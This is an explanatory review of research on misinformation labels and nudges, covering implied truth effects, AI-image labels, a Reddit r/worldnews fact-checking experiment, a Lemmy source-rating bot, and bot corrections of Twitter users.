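In Study 2, a tag reduced sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, while sharing of untagged false headlines rose by 6.4 points. At those rates, a platform would have to tag more than 32% of false headlines to reduce their overall sharing. Pennycook and colleagues give a similar threshold of one-third, although the averages from Study 1 put it closer to 21%.

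A leaked Facebook email from 2017 indicated that a tag took more than three days to appear after fact-checkers disputed a story, so even stories that eventually get a tag spend their first days without one. Misleading stories built on real events may also benefit from having no tag, because fact-checkers usually reserve tags for blatant falsehoods.

Adding "TRUE" tags eliminated the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it. But the tags also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had verified. If fact-checkers verified only a few of the true stories on a platform, people might share the rest less. Verifying true stories would also take time that fact-checkers could spend on false ones.

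### What readers can infer from a missing tag

It is tempting to call the implied truth effect a mistake, but up to a point it is sound reasoning. Suppose half of all headlines are false. Fact-checkers tag 40% of the false ones and never tag a true one, so all the true headlines and 60% of the false ones have no tag. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an untagged headline is true:

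P(true | no tag) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are true, and 20 of the 50 false ones are tagged "false". Of the 80 untagged headlines, 50 are true, which is 62.5%. A reader who knows nothing else about a headline should therefore raise her confidence in it from 50% to 62.5% when she sees no tag. She will also put more trust in the 30 untagged false headlines, because she cannot tell them apart from the 50 true ones.

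If p is the share of headlines that are true and c is the share of false ones that get a tag, the probability that an untagged headline is true is p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)). This is larger than p whenever fact-checkers tag any false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues' model also allows for mistakes by fact-checkers and gives the same qualitative result.

Readers who overestimate how many false headlines get tagged will trust untagged headlines too much. If half of all headlines are true, a reader who assumes that fact-checkers catch 80% of the false ones will calculate the probability that an untagged headline is true as 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. If they actually catch only 40%, her estimate is 21 percentage points too high.

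The table extends the example, assuming that readers completely disbelieve tagged headlines. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Real coverage | Coverage the reader assumes | Average belief in true headlines | Average belief in false headlines | Discernment | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | – | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.25 |
| 40% | 40% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 points | 0.19 |
| 40% | 80% | 83% | 50% | 33 points | 0.22 |
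| 10% | 80% | 83% | 75% | 8 points | 0.33 |

If the reader assumes 80% coverage but the real figure is 40%, her extra trust in untagged falsehoods exactly cancels her disbelief in the tagged ones. Her discernment is higher than if she had known the real coverage, because she also believes true headlines more strongly, but her probabilities are less accurate. If real coverage is 10%, her average belief in false headlines rises from 50% to 75%, and her Brier score is worse than if she had never seen a tag.

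By this standard, the participants in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments were right to trust untagged headlines more. In the Study 2 group that saw only "FALSE" tags, 16 of the 20 untagged headlines were true, so an untagged headline had an 80% chance of being true, up from 50%. The researchers had also told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. In the group that also saw "TRUE" tags, four untagged headlines were true and four were false, so the chance was back to 50% and the model predicts no implied truth effect.

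The same habit is much less justified on a real platform. At the 3% coverage that Mantzarlis found for notes on Instagram, the correct probability in our example would be 50.8%, so a missing tag is almost no evidence that a headline is true. Yet when asked about the untagged headlines, 21.5% of participants in Study 1 answered that fact-checkers had checked and verified them, although nobody had told them so.

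### Labels on AI-generated images

An "AI-generated" label describes an image's origin, not the truth of the claim beside it, but readers seem to treat it as a warning tag. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half was split evenly between AI-generated and human-made images.

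A control group saw no labels. A second group saw a label on every AI-generated image. In a third group, one in three posts was mislabeled, either because an AI-generated image had no label or because a human-made image had one. Participants judged whether each claim was true and rated their confidence.

Compared with the control group, people who saw labels were slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI-generated images (84.9% correctly rejected when the image had a label, 82.1% when it did not). But they were also more likely to reject true claims with AI-generated images and to believe false claims with human-made ones. Sensitivity, the signal-detection measure of discernment, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. That drop is tiny and barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is safer to conclude that the labels did not improve discernment. They did not change people's confidence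 either.

The pattern resembles the implied truth effect, but the reasoning behind it is weaker. A missing tag was evidence that a headline was true in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, but not here, because half the posts were false whether or not the image came from AI.

The experiment may make people look more foolish than they are. Realistic AI-generated images rarely accompany true news, so Höltervennhoff and colleagues had to create true posts with such images by rewriting the captions of false ones. Being suspicious of a labelled image in an ordinary feed may therefore be sensible. Trusting a photograph more because it has no label is harder to defend, since real photographs with misleading captions are a common kind of misinformation that AI labels aren't designed to catch.

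Other studies found mixed results. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations and a "False" label lowered it by 0.23, a difference that was not significant. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, Li and Yang (2024) found that AI labels on text had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or willingness to share. Altay and Gilardi (2024), cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that AI labels on headlines reduced trust in those headlines but did not affect unlabelled ones. The spillover to unlabelled posts may therefore be specific to images, or it may not replicate.

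If "false" tags make untagged headlines seem more credible, patchy labelling makes the problem worse. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They uploaded AI-generated content that carried standard technical markers of its origin, and the platforms labelled only 61% of it. Experts also checked 500 posts on sensitive topics for deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts found.

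In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, 76% of the participants who saw labels for AI-generated images said they would like to have them on real platforms. Many thought some labels were missing. Even in the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had noticed AI-generated images without one. But participants still relied on the labels. They were more likely to believe claims with AI-generated images in the group where some of those images were unlabeled than in the group where all of them were labeled.

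## An automated request to check the facts on Reddit's r/worldnews

In the winter of 2016–17, the moderators of r/worldnews tried asking readers to look for evidence themselves, rather than giving them someone else's judgment as warning tags and source ratings do. r/worldnews is an international news community on Reddit, a discussion site where members vote posts up or down, and it had more than 14 million subscribers at the time. J. Nathan Matias, then a doctoral student at MIT, ran the trial with software that pinned the request to the top of randomly chosen discussions. The request increased the share of comments that contained links. It may also have lowered the articles' rankings on Reddit, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

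### How the experiment worked

As Matias (2023) explains in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, the moderators first listed news sites that readers often reported for inaccuracy, poor sourcing and sensational claims. Most were British tabloids such as the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun*, but the list also included the *New York Post*. About 2.4% of the 914 articles submitted each day came from the listed sites, and moderators removed more than half of those, often after several hours.

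The software, called CivilServant, looked for new links every minute. When it found one to a listed site, it randomly did one of three things:

- It posted nothing.
- It pinned a comment encouraging readers to research the story and post links to further evidence (the fact-checking message).
- It pinned the same comment with an extra sentence suggesting that readers consider downvoting the article (the downvoting message). According to Nieman Lab's *Reddit's /r/worldnews community used a series of nudges* (2017), the suggestion applied "if you can't independently verify these claims".

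Both messages asked for evidence without calling the article false. Unlike the bot on Lemmy, they did not rate the publisher. Regular readers could still have taken them as a warning, because the messages appeared only under links to sites with a bad reputation. The software chose articles based on their publisher, much as a source rating judges them, and Matias did not assess which articles were accurate. If the messages made articles less prominent, they may have affected true stories as well as false ones.

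The control discussions had no pinned comment, so it is hard to separate the effect of asking for evidence from the effect of putting any official-looking notice above the conversation.

### More links, but fewer comments

The analysis covers 1,104 discussions from 7 December 2016 to 15 February 2017. Of these, 869 had at least one eligible comment, for a total of 35,090 eligible comments. Matias excluded the pinned messages and comments from five common bots. He also ignored links to image sites and other Reddit pages.

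Both messages made comments more likely to contain a link (p = 0.003 for the fact-checking message and 0.032 for the downvoting message). Articles from the listed sites received 494 comments a day, and Matias estimates that encouraging fact-checking could lead 27 more of them to include a link, an increase of about 5.5 percentage points.

This estimate assumes that people would keep posting as many comments as before. But discussions with the fact-checking message averaged only 12 comments, compared with 22 for the downvoting message and 61 for no message. Suppose 4% of comments contain a link without the fact-checking message and 9.5% do with it. A discussion of 61 comments without the message would then have two or three comments with links, while a discussion of 12 with the message would have about one. The message would have raised the proportion of comments with links but reduced their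 number.

Nieman Lab reported an early analysis that suggested the opposite effect, with the messages roughly doubling the number of comments with links in each discussion. That analysis included the first days of the experiment. Matias later dropped those days because Reddit had changed how it calculated scores.

The gap between 12 and 61 comments is hard to interpret. Each group had 368 discussions, so a single thread with 10,000 comments would raise its group's average by 27. The message may have put some people off commenting, or the articles may have ranked lower and reached fewer potential commenters. Matias is cautious because the comment counts could be a result of the lower ranking rather than a cause of it.

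He also did not evaluate the links, so a comment counted equally whether it linked to a careful report or to another tabloid repeating the same story. He did not measure the tone of the discussions either, which is a particular problem with articles like these. Hanley and Durumeric found that Reddit comments on articles from unreliable news sites were 32% more likely to be toxic than comments on reliable news.

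### The feared feedback loop

Reddit's software ranks posts partly by how people react to them. The moderators worried that a request for evidence would produce more comments, which the software would treat as a sign of popularity. It would then show the article to more people, some of whom would comment too. By debunking a story, readers could expose thousands more people to it.

In the interview *How Citizen Science is Helping to Improve Human-Algorithm Behavior*, Matias (2023) describes a precedent that the moderators had not yet heard of. The Panzagar campaign in Myanmar encouraged people on Facebook to respond to hatred with messages of peace. According to its organisers, Facebook's ranking software treated those responses as evidence that hateful posts were popular and showed the posts to more people.

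Matias shared the moderators' concern. Before the experiment, he publicly predicted that the fact-checking message would move articles up the rankings and that the suggestion to downvote might reduce this effect.

### What happened to the rankings

The preregistered test compared the highest position that articles reached in their first seven hours. Neither message made a significant difference (p was between 0.08 and 0.09 for the fact-checking message and about 0.19 for the downvoting message).

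Matias suspected that this test had missed an effect because articles with messages were competing with each other in the same ranking. He ran an exploratory analysis, which he had not preregistered, and estimated the effect separately at every four-minute interval over the seven hours, giving 105 estimates per message. He adjusted for the number of other articles with messages in the top 300 and for whether moderators had removed the article.

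In this analysis, the fact-checking message lowered articles by as many as 25 positions out of 300. The effect peaked shortly after the first hour and then faded. Reddit's first page usually showed fewer than ten articles, so a drop of that size would hide a prominent article from most readers. Matias detected no effect from the downvoting message.

The 25-position drop in rank is surprising, and useful if it holds up, but it is the largest of many estimates, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Complete ranking data were available for only 516 articles, or about 172 in each group. As articles with messages fell, articles without them could also have moved up into their places, making the gap look larger, although the analysis tries to adjust for this. Since the planned test found no effect, the drop is best treated as a promising hypothesis.

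The difference in rank between the two messages was indistinguishable from chance, so suggesting downvotes may not have cancelled the benefit of asking for evidence. Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Nathan Matias on The Social impact of real-time algorithm decisions* (2017), a set of rough notes on a talk, lists several plausible reasons why it might have. Some readers may have upvoted articles to spite the moderators, or recruited friends to vote. Being asked to do two things may also have delayed people's votes until they mattered less.

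### Why votes probably mattered more than comments

Reddit had published an old, incomplete version of the code for its default ranking. That version used votes and age but ignored the number of comments. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the formula was essentially:

ranking value = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (time of posting in seconds) / 45,000

Because the old formula uses the logarithm of a post's vote score, halving that score lowers the post's ranking by about 0.3 points, as much as posting it nearly four hours earlier would. In the early analysis covered by Nieman Lab, articles with the fact-checking message had about half the score of articles without a message after 24 hours. Under the old formula, that difference would matter a great deal on a page that favours fresh news. The live version of the code was different, so this is only a rough guide.

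Other evidence also points to votes. In Matias's final analysis, both messages lowered articles' vote scores over time. In a separate voting experiment on Reddit, posts that the researchers upvoted were 25% more likely to reach the front page than posts they left alone, one of the researchers told Inverse.

Matias believes that a few people posted evidence early in each discussion, and that later readers saw it and gave the article fewer upvotes. This is plausible, but he could not observe individual votes. Readers might instead have taken the pinned message as a sign of official disapproval and withheld their upvotes without looking at the evidence. Either response would lower the article's ranking, but the request would have helped people judge the story only if they had read the evidence.

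The effect may also depend on Reddit's software. In the first days of the experiment, before Reddit changed its scoring, the fact-checking message appears to have raised articles' scores sharply, as the moderators had feared. Only about 140 articles fall in that period, and readers may have needed time to get used to the message. Still, the same request might not lower rankings on another platform, or on Reddit today. CivilServant's *Reddit Mods*, a call for volunteers, invited other communities to repeat the test because a practice that works in one may work differently in another.

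### Fact-checks elsewhere on Reddit

Bond and Garrett (2023), in *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, studied what happened when users posted fact-checks without a bot prompting them. They searched for Reddit comments from 2016 to 2018 that answered a post with a link to PolitiFact, Snopes or the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, and classified each post by the fact-checker's rating. They also found posts that linked to the same news stories but had no such comment. The two sets of posts made up about 29,000 conversations.

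| Average per conversation | True, with fact-check | False, with fact-check | True, no fact-check | False, no fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 930 | 582 | 61 | 87 |
| People commenting | 286 | 153 | 22 | 22 |
| Hours from first to last comment | 323 | 235 | 70 | 70 |

Conversations with a fact-check were far larger and longer. This fits the feedback loop that the r/worldnews moderators feared, but popularity could easily explain the difference, because a thread with 900 comments has many more chances to attract a fact-check than one with 60.

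The timing of comments is more informative. Comments on false posts came faster and faster until someone posted a fact-check, then dropped off more quickly than comments on true or partly true posts. This fits the idea that fact-checks reduce interest in false stories. But fact-checks may be more common in communities that welcome them, and members there might have lost interest anyway. Bond and Garrett also did not verify that each fact-check was about the linked article, so some commenters may have been correcting a different claim.

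### What happens when people search for themselves

Matias did not ask readers what they believed, so his experiment can't show whether looking for evidence made them more accurate. There is some reason to worry that it may not have. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which they encouraged or required Americans to search online before judging popular news articles. (Kevin Aslett also led the NewsGuard trial.) Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common answer as correct.

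Experiments 1 and 5 compared people who searched with a separate group not told to search. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often participants rated articles true, and the resulting change in discernment.

| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recent news | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
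| 2. Recent news, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) | −5.0 |
| 3. Same articles months later, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. COVID-19 news, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) | −3.7 |
| 5. Recent news, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed theirs to "false or misleading".

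But searching tended to raise belief in true articles too, which is the opposite of general scepticism. Its effect on discernment is unclear. It was slightly positive in the two experiments with separate groups and negative in the three that asked the same people twice. A weakness of those three is that they had no group that reconsidered its answers without searching. Participants could also answer "could not determine", so searching may have raised belief in both kinds of article partly by leading undecided people to make a judgement.

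The fifth experiment suggests why searching can mislead. A browser extension recorded participants' top ten Google results. When they searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, compared with 15% for true articles. Participants whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles, but those who saw only very reliable sites were not. This comparison was not randomised, because people's results depended on what they typed.

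About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address. Among those about false articles, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so people who copied it mostly found other sources telling the same story.

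The fact-checkers often disagreed with each other, so "false" is a less certain category than it appears in the table. When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose rating would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the results were in the same direction, but some were no longer statistically significant. The experiments ended in 2021, and search results may have changed since.

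Searching may work better in a public discussion than alone. On r/worldnews, one person who found a good source could share it with everyone, and others could challenge a bad one. Still, a request to "check the facts" would probably be more useful if it included instructions, such as to search for the underlying event instead of pasting in the headline.

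## A bias-rating bot in Lemmy's news communities

Lemmy is a network of Reddit-like forums. Volunteers run each site under their own rules, but members of one site can usually read and comment on the others. In July 2024, the administrators of Lemmy.World, one of the largest sites, introduced a bot that replied to news links with a private company's ratings of the publisher. The messages on r/worldnews had instead asked readers to find evidence for themselves. Many readers argued about the bot, and the moderators of the site's general news community dropped it within about six weeks.

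### What the bot posted

In *Media Bias Fact Check*, Rooki (2024) announced the bot on behalf of the administrators. They saw undisclosed bias in the news as a growing problem, especially with an American election approaching, and wanted readers to know a story's publisher as well as its content.

The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Each reply gave the publisher's political bias, factual record and overall credibility, and linked to Ground News, where readers could look up other coverage of the story. The bot's first reply, under the post announcing it, amused commenters because it included Media Bias/Fact Check's "High" rating of itself.

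Rooki wrote that the other rating services charged for automated access or didn't offer it, while Media Bias/Fact Check provided it free. The ratings were only advisory, and moderators would not remove posts or ban people because of them.

Moderators also hoped the bot would save them work. In *Soliciting Feedback for Improvements to the Media Bias Fact Checker Bot*, a thread from later that summer, the moderators of the general news community said they were volunteers with regular lives and that the bot had been helpful, but they gave no figures. It is unclear why the bot had to comment publicly under every story to help them, since it could have sent them the ratings privately.

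### How Media Bias/Fact Check rates publishers

The site started in 2015 and combines "objective measures and subjective analysis", according to the University of Illinois Library's *Media Bias Fact Check*. Its owner, Dave Van Zandt, has the final say on what it publishes.

*Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC)*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, describes the rating method as of December 2024. Reviewers placed each outlet on a seven-step scale from "extreme left" to "extreme right" based on its wording, sourcing, story selection and political affiliation. The scale now runs from −10 to +10 and combines four weighted categories, including economic policy, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*. Media Bias/Fact Check acknowledges that there is no universally accepted formula for measuring political bias and that its ratings involve human judgment.

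The factual rating depends heavily on failed fact-checks, where independent fact-checkers found that the outlet had published something false or misleading. Reviewers count only failures from the previous five years that the outlet has not corrected. They can also lower the rating for poor sourcing or undisclosed ownership.

The overall credibility rating depends on political bias as well as accuracy. In the replies to Rooki, a defender of the bot argued that partisanship alone can't lower an accurate outlet's rating below "High", because an outlet can lose at most two points out of ten for political bias. A critic responded by working through the scoring, which gives an outlet points for its factual record, its lack of political bias and its traffic, and requires six for "High" credibility. The table applies these rules to two outlets with the same factual record.

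| | Centrist outlet | Partisan outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Factual record ("Mixed") | 1 | 1 |
| Lack of political bias | 3 | 1 |
| High traffic | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |
| Credibility | High | Medium |

The critic concluded that being centrist can make up for a mediocre factual record. The defender replied that the effect was slight and would matter only in edge cases. Even a slight effect is awkward in a label that readers will take as a measure of trustworthiness.

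### Disputes over political bias

The bot described the BBC as "Left-Center", and one user asked others to work out why. The reviewers had cited research that found the BBC leaning right on business, immigration and religion. They had also noted a negative tone towards Donald Trump, then concluded that the BBC's choice of stories slightly favoured the left. They did not explain how they had measured this.

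Media Bias/Fact Check explained its rating of the BBC poorly, but the rating itself was fairly conventional. AllSides' *BBC News Bias* rates the BBC's online news "Center", with some signs of leaning left. Ad Fontes Media's *BBC Bias and Reliability* gives it −1.36 on a scale from −42 to +42, about 3% of the way from the centre to the left end.

This agreement does little to answer the most common objection, that the scale was American. Many of the bot's readers were not American, and it posted in a world news community. Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) defines its political categories by the positions of current American elected officials, so another rater's agreement may only show that both use the same centre. Defenders of the bot replied that any centre would annoy somebody, because Americans, French people and Poles disagree about what counts as centre-left.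 That's true, but it is a reason to state the standard in the label, and several critics asked for such a disclaimer.

One defender argued that where raters place the centre hardly matters as long as they order outlets correctly from left to right. That argument holds only if political differences fit on a single left-right scale. If a rater gives equal weight to economic and social policy, an outlet that scores −8 on economic policy and +8 on social policy will average zero. Readers would see the same label for that outlet as for one that scores zero on each, even though the two outlets differ on both.

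In the argument over the *Jerusalem Post*, a critic complained that the label "Right-Center" made a newspaper with heavily slanted coverage of the war in Gaza look nearly neutral. A defender quoted the full report, in which the reviewers had written that most of the paper's stories about the war favoured the Israeli government. The two largely agreed about the newspaper, but the critic wanted to know its position on the war, which a general left-right rating can't express. Readers had to click through from the label to the full report to find that information.

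### Disputes over factual accuracy

Some critics of the bias ratings wanted to keep the factual ratings because readers could at least look up the failed fact-checks, but the factual ratings also had problems.

The *Guardian* was the most contested example. Its factual record was rated "Mixed", the same as the far-right site Breitbart's, according to one critic. The reviewers acknowledged that most of its stories were accurate. The critic counted about five failed fact-checks and estimated that the *Guardian* published about 25 stories a day, which would be roughly one failure per 9,000 stories over five years. The real error rate must be higher, because fact-checkers examine very few stories. Still, counting failures without accounting for output penalises large publishers and those that fact-checkers watch closely. One of the bot's most persistent defenders thought the rating was reasonable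 but regularly posted *Guardian* stories, so he evidently didn't read "Mixed" as a reason to avoid them.

The Cradle, a Middle East news site, also had a "Mixed" factual rating, although the reviewers listed no failed fact-checks. A defender explained that the site did not disclose its owners, which lowers the rating under the published method. Hidden ownership is a good reason for caution, but a reader who saw only "Factual Reporting: Mixed" would naturally assume that The Cradle had published falsehoods.

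In other cases the bot rated the wrong thing. A critic found an unsubstantiated report on MSN that Hamas had beheaded babies, and noted that Media Bias/Fact Check gave MSN a high factual rating. MSN republishes articles from other outlets, so its rating reveals little about those outlets. The Lemmy.World moderator jordanlund later announced a ban on links to such aggregators, partly because they led the bot to rate the wrong publisher. Another user noticed that the bot treated a *New York Times* opinion piece as ordinary news.

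Ratings also go out of date. In 2024 the bot listed the BBC's factual record as "High". Media Bias/Fact Check's *BBC* (2016), revised in April 2026, now lists it as "Mostly Factual", partly because the BBC edited a Trump speech in a way that made him look worse. The bot's old replies still show the old rating.

Some of the arguments were productive. In two of them, a critic of the bot got useful evidence from another user who had followed the links. In the first, the critic objected that The Intercept was rated only "Mostly Factual" despite having no recent failed fact-checks. A defender pointed out that the site had once published fabricated work, and the critic accepted the rating. In the second, a critic dismissed a failed fact-check of Al Jazeera as a dispute over data that was later updated. A defender read the fact-check and found that Al Jazeera had attributed its figures to a UN report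 that did not exist.

### Complaints about the bot itself

Many people disliked the bot for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its ratings. Its replies were long, and on some phone apps they filled the screen. They included a request for donations to Media Bias/Fact Check, which looked like an advertisement. They also counted as comments, so people would open a discussion and find only the bot's comment.

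Many of the bot's comments were also uninformative. Media Bias/Fact Check's current data includes credibility ratings for roughly 10,600 outlets, and about 56% of them are rated "High". The proportion was probably higher among links on Lemmy.World, where moderators already removed the worst sources. Several users suggested that the bot should comment only on unreliable sources. Another replied that readers then couldn't tell whether a source was fine or the bot had broken down. Selective warnings could also have made sources without warnings seem more credible, which is known as an implied truth effect.

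A deeper objection was that a rating under every story gave one small company too much authority. Critics worried that people who rarely read the articles would use the rating as an excuse to dismiss them. Defenders answered that anyone could ignore it, and that even an imperfect rating got people thinking about sources. A user called pelespirit loved the bot because it was so easy to reply to it and disagree, and posted a long account of who owns the *New York Times* as an example, though such a reply helps only the readers who see it.

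The administrators' responses made matters worse. They had invited feedback, but two days after the announcement Rooki wrote that people wanted the bot gone because its low rating of their favourite news site had hurt their feelings. Some critics were abusive and some were defending favourite outlets, but others had written detailed criticisms of the method. Rooki repeatedly told critics to block the bot, which was reasonable advice for those who found its comments too long but didn't help those who thought it was misleading other people.

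Moderators also deleted some critical comments posted under the bot's replies. One moderator explained that pasting the same text into several discussions was spam, regardless of its content. The user who posted the comments answered that only one had appeared twice, and that a reply to a rating was a sensible place to question the rater. Whoever was right, the deletions made the moderators appear to be protecting the label from scrutiny.

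### What the downvotes mean

The bot was extraordinarily unpopular. *MediaBiasFactChecker almost broke the whole system* describes its effect on an unrelated moderation bot, which ranks Lemmy users by who supports and opposes whom. The calculation separates opposing camps but doesn't identify which one contains the trolls, so half the time the ranking comes out upside down. To correct this, the programmer had assumed that the most popular user's score would always be further from zero than the least popular user's. The rating bot's score came within 1% of violating that assumption. If it had, the moderation bot would have banned the ordinary users and readmitted the trolls.

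The downvotes show strong dislike of the bot, but they are a poor measure of whether people rejected its ratings. A bot that comments under every news story can collect far more downvotes than any person, and a small group of determined users could cast many of them. Some people downvoted it only to move human comments above it.

The comments are not a representative sample either. The general news community had about 15,000 monthly active users at one point, and only those who chose to join the argument left comments. Silent readers may have used the ratings, ignored them or blocked the bot. The administrators did not randomly select discussions to leave unrated, so there is no control group, and nobody tested whether readers became better at judging the news. The threads do show a backlash, in which many users rejected both the rater and the people who had chosen it.

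### The changes and the bot's fate

The moderators first tried to make the bot less intrusive. They removed the request for donations and put the details in a section that readers had to click to open. This shortened the replies but hid the ratings, and one user complained in the feedback thread that the ratings were the bot's only reason to exist.

They also proposed an open-source score that would combine several raters. This would have reduced dependence on one company, but it might not have changed many factual ratings, because expert raters broadly agree about which outlets are reliable. Defenders of the bot cited that agreement as evidence that Media Bias/Fact Check was not politically biased. The agreement is weaker evidence for that claim, because the raters in the study were judging outlets' quality rather than their political leaning.

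Another proposal was to let members vote on sources. One commenter warned that this would reward outlets that Lemmy's users already agreed with. Others wanted to replace the bot with a pinned guide to judging news, but a moderator doubted that the people who most needed the guide would read it.

The most developed alternative was Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources, where editors record and explain their consensus on each outlet. Its entries can be more specific than a single score. The list rates *Rolling Stone* as generally reliable on culture but rates its political coverage since 2011 as generally unreliable. This detail makes the list more informative but harder to automate, because the software has to identify an article's topic. A user wrote code to extract the ratings, and an administrator reported adding them to the bot.

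By then the general news community had left. JonsJava, one of its moderators, announced that the team wanted no further part in the project until it had a tool that combined several raters, because "one source of truth isn't enough". Surviving copies of the post are undated, but its place in his posting history puts it between late August and the presidential debate of 10 September 2024.

The administrators later removed the bot from the politics community at its moderators' request, according to one administrator, who also offered to shut it down entirely if the world news community's moderators agreed. The public threads don't show whether they agreed, when the bot posted its last rating, or whether the promised combined score ever replaced it.

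## Bots that corrected people on Twitter

The bot on Lemmy rated the publisher of every news link, so it did not single anyone out. In early 2020, a team based mainly at MIT used automated Twitter accounts, posing as ordinary people, to publicly tell individual users that a political story they had shared might be false. *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reports that the corrected users then retweeted slightly worse news sources, more partisan content and more toxic language. The researchers did not ask whether these users still believed the original story.

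### How the experiment worked

The team chose 2,000 users who had shared one of eleven false articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. One article claimed that Donald Trump had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog.

*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same campaign in more detail. The researchers excluded accounts with more than 10,000 followers. They wanted a politically balanced sample, but about three-quarters of the users they chose were conservative.

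The researchers created twelve bots, six of them posing as Democrats and six as Republicans. They set the accounts up about three months in advance, bought each one 1,000 followers and had it retweet politicians and news outlets from its supposed side. Some users also got a follow and three likes from their bot the day before the correction.

The correction was a public reply, such as "I'm uncertain about this article — it might not be true", followed by a link to the Snopes fact-check. Users did not know that they were in an experiment or that the account was a bot. The university's ethics board waived the usual consent requirement, and the researchers decided not to tell people afterwards because a public message would have revealed that they had shared false news.

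The researchers sorted users into similar groups and randomly chose the day on which each group would get its corrections. This stepped-wedge design let them compare people who had just been corrected with people who were still waiting. Because both groups were on Twitter on the same days, a big news story would not distort the comparison.

According to 1Cademy's *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), a set of student notes on the paper, the bots sent 1,586 corrections over 14 days before Twitter suspended them. The 414 users they had not reached stayed in the comparison group. Of the corrections sent, 132 failed to arrive, but the researchers still counted those users as corrected, so the results are intent-to-treat effects. The effect on people who received a correction would be about 9% larger.

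Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about corrections in general. The comparison group received no reply, so some of the effect might come from getting any reply from a stranger. The corrections also arrived about 81 days after the original tweets, and a reply to a tweet that old may be more unsettling than a prompt one.

### What people shared afterwards

The table combines figures from MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* and 1Cademy. It covers the 24 hours after a correction.

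| | How the researchers measured it | Retweets | Original tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source quality | Fact-checkers' ratings of 60 news sites | 1–1.4% lower | No detectable change |
| Partisan slant | Distance of the linked site from political neutrality | Just over 1% higher | No detectable change |
| Toxicity | Score from 0 to 1 from Google's Perspective software | About 3% higher | No detectable change |

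These changes are small. If the sources someone retweeted had averaged 60 points out of 100, a correction would have lowered the average to about 59. The increase in toxicity was also slight, and it appeared in retweets, which mostly repeat other people's words. People's own writing did not become measurably more toxic.

Some of the publicity overstated the findings. MIT News announced that users "post even more misinformation" after a correction, and Vice's *Confronting Disinformation Spreaders on Twitter Only Makes It Worse, MIT Scientists Say* reported that the corrections had backfired. The experiment measured the average quality of sources, which can fall without anyone sharing more false stories. It did not measure belief, so it can't show backfire, only that users' behaviour on other content got worse.

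According to 1Cademy, the questions the paper leaves for future research include how long the effect lasts and what happens when someone receives several corrections.

### Embarrassment, partisanship or conflict

The result surprised the researchers because they had previously found that asking people to judge the accuracy of one random headline improved the quality of the news they shared afterwards. A correction could have been an even stronger reminder to think about accuracy.

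David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks attention may explain the difference between retweets and original tweets. People spend some time writing a tweet but decide to retweet almost instantly, so anything that diverts their attention should affect retweets more. His best guess is that a public correction embarrassed people, who then thought about how they looked to others instead of whether the news was accurate.

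This explanation fits the data, but anger could also explain them. Retweeting is the quickest way to hit back at the other side, so a resentful user might change what she retweets but not what she writes herself. The researchers recorded neither attention nor emotion. Similarly, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, found no overall change in corrected users' original posts after a Community Note.

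The corrections' harmful effects were slightly larger when the bot appeared to belong to the user's own party, which is evidence against the idea that people were reacting to an attack by a political opponent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 18% of the corrections failed to arrive when a bot from the opposing party had followed the user the day before, compared with 4–6% in the other conditions. Martel and colleagues think this was largely because users had blocked the bot. Counting people who never got the correction would make the effect of opposing bots look slightly smaller, and the difference between the parties was also slight.

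People can also feel threatened by a correction no matter who sends it. A Republican who has shared a flattering story about Trump loses a useful argument even if a fellow Republican points out that the story is false. That might explain why retweets became more partisan.

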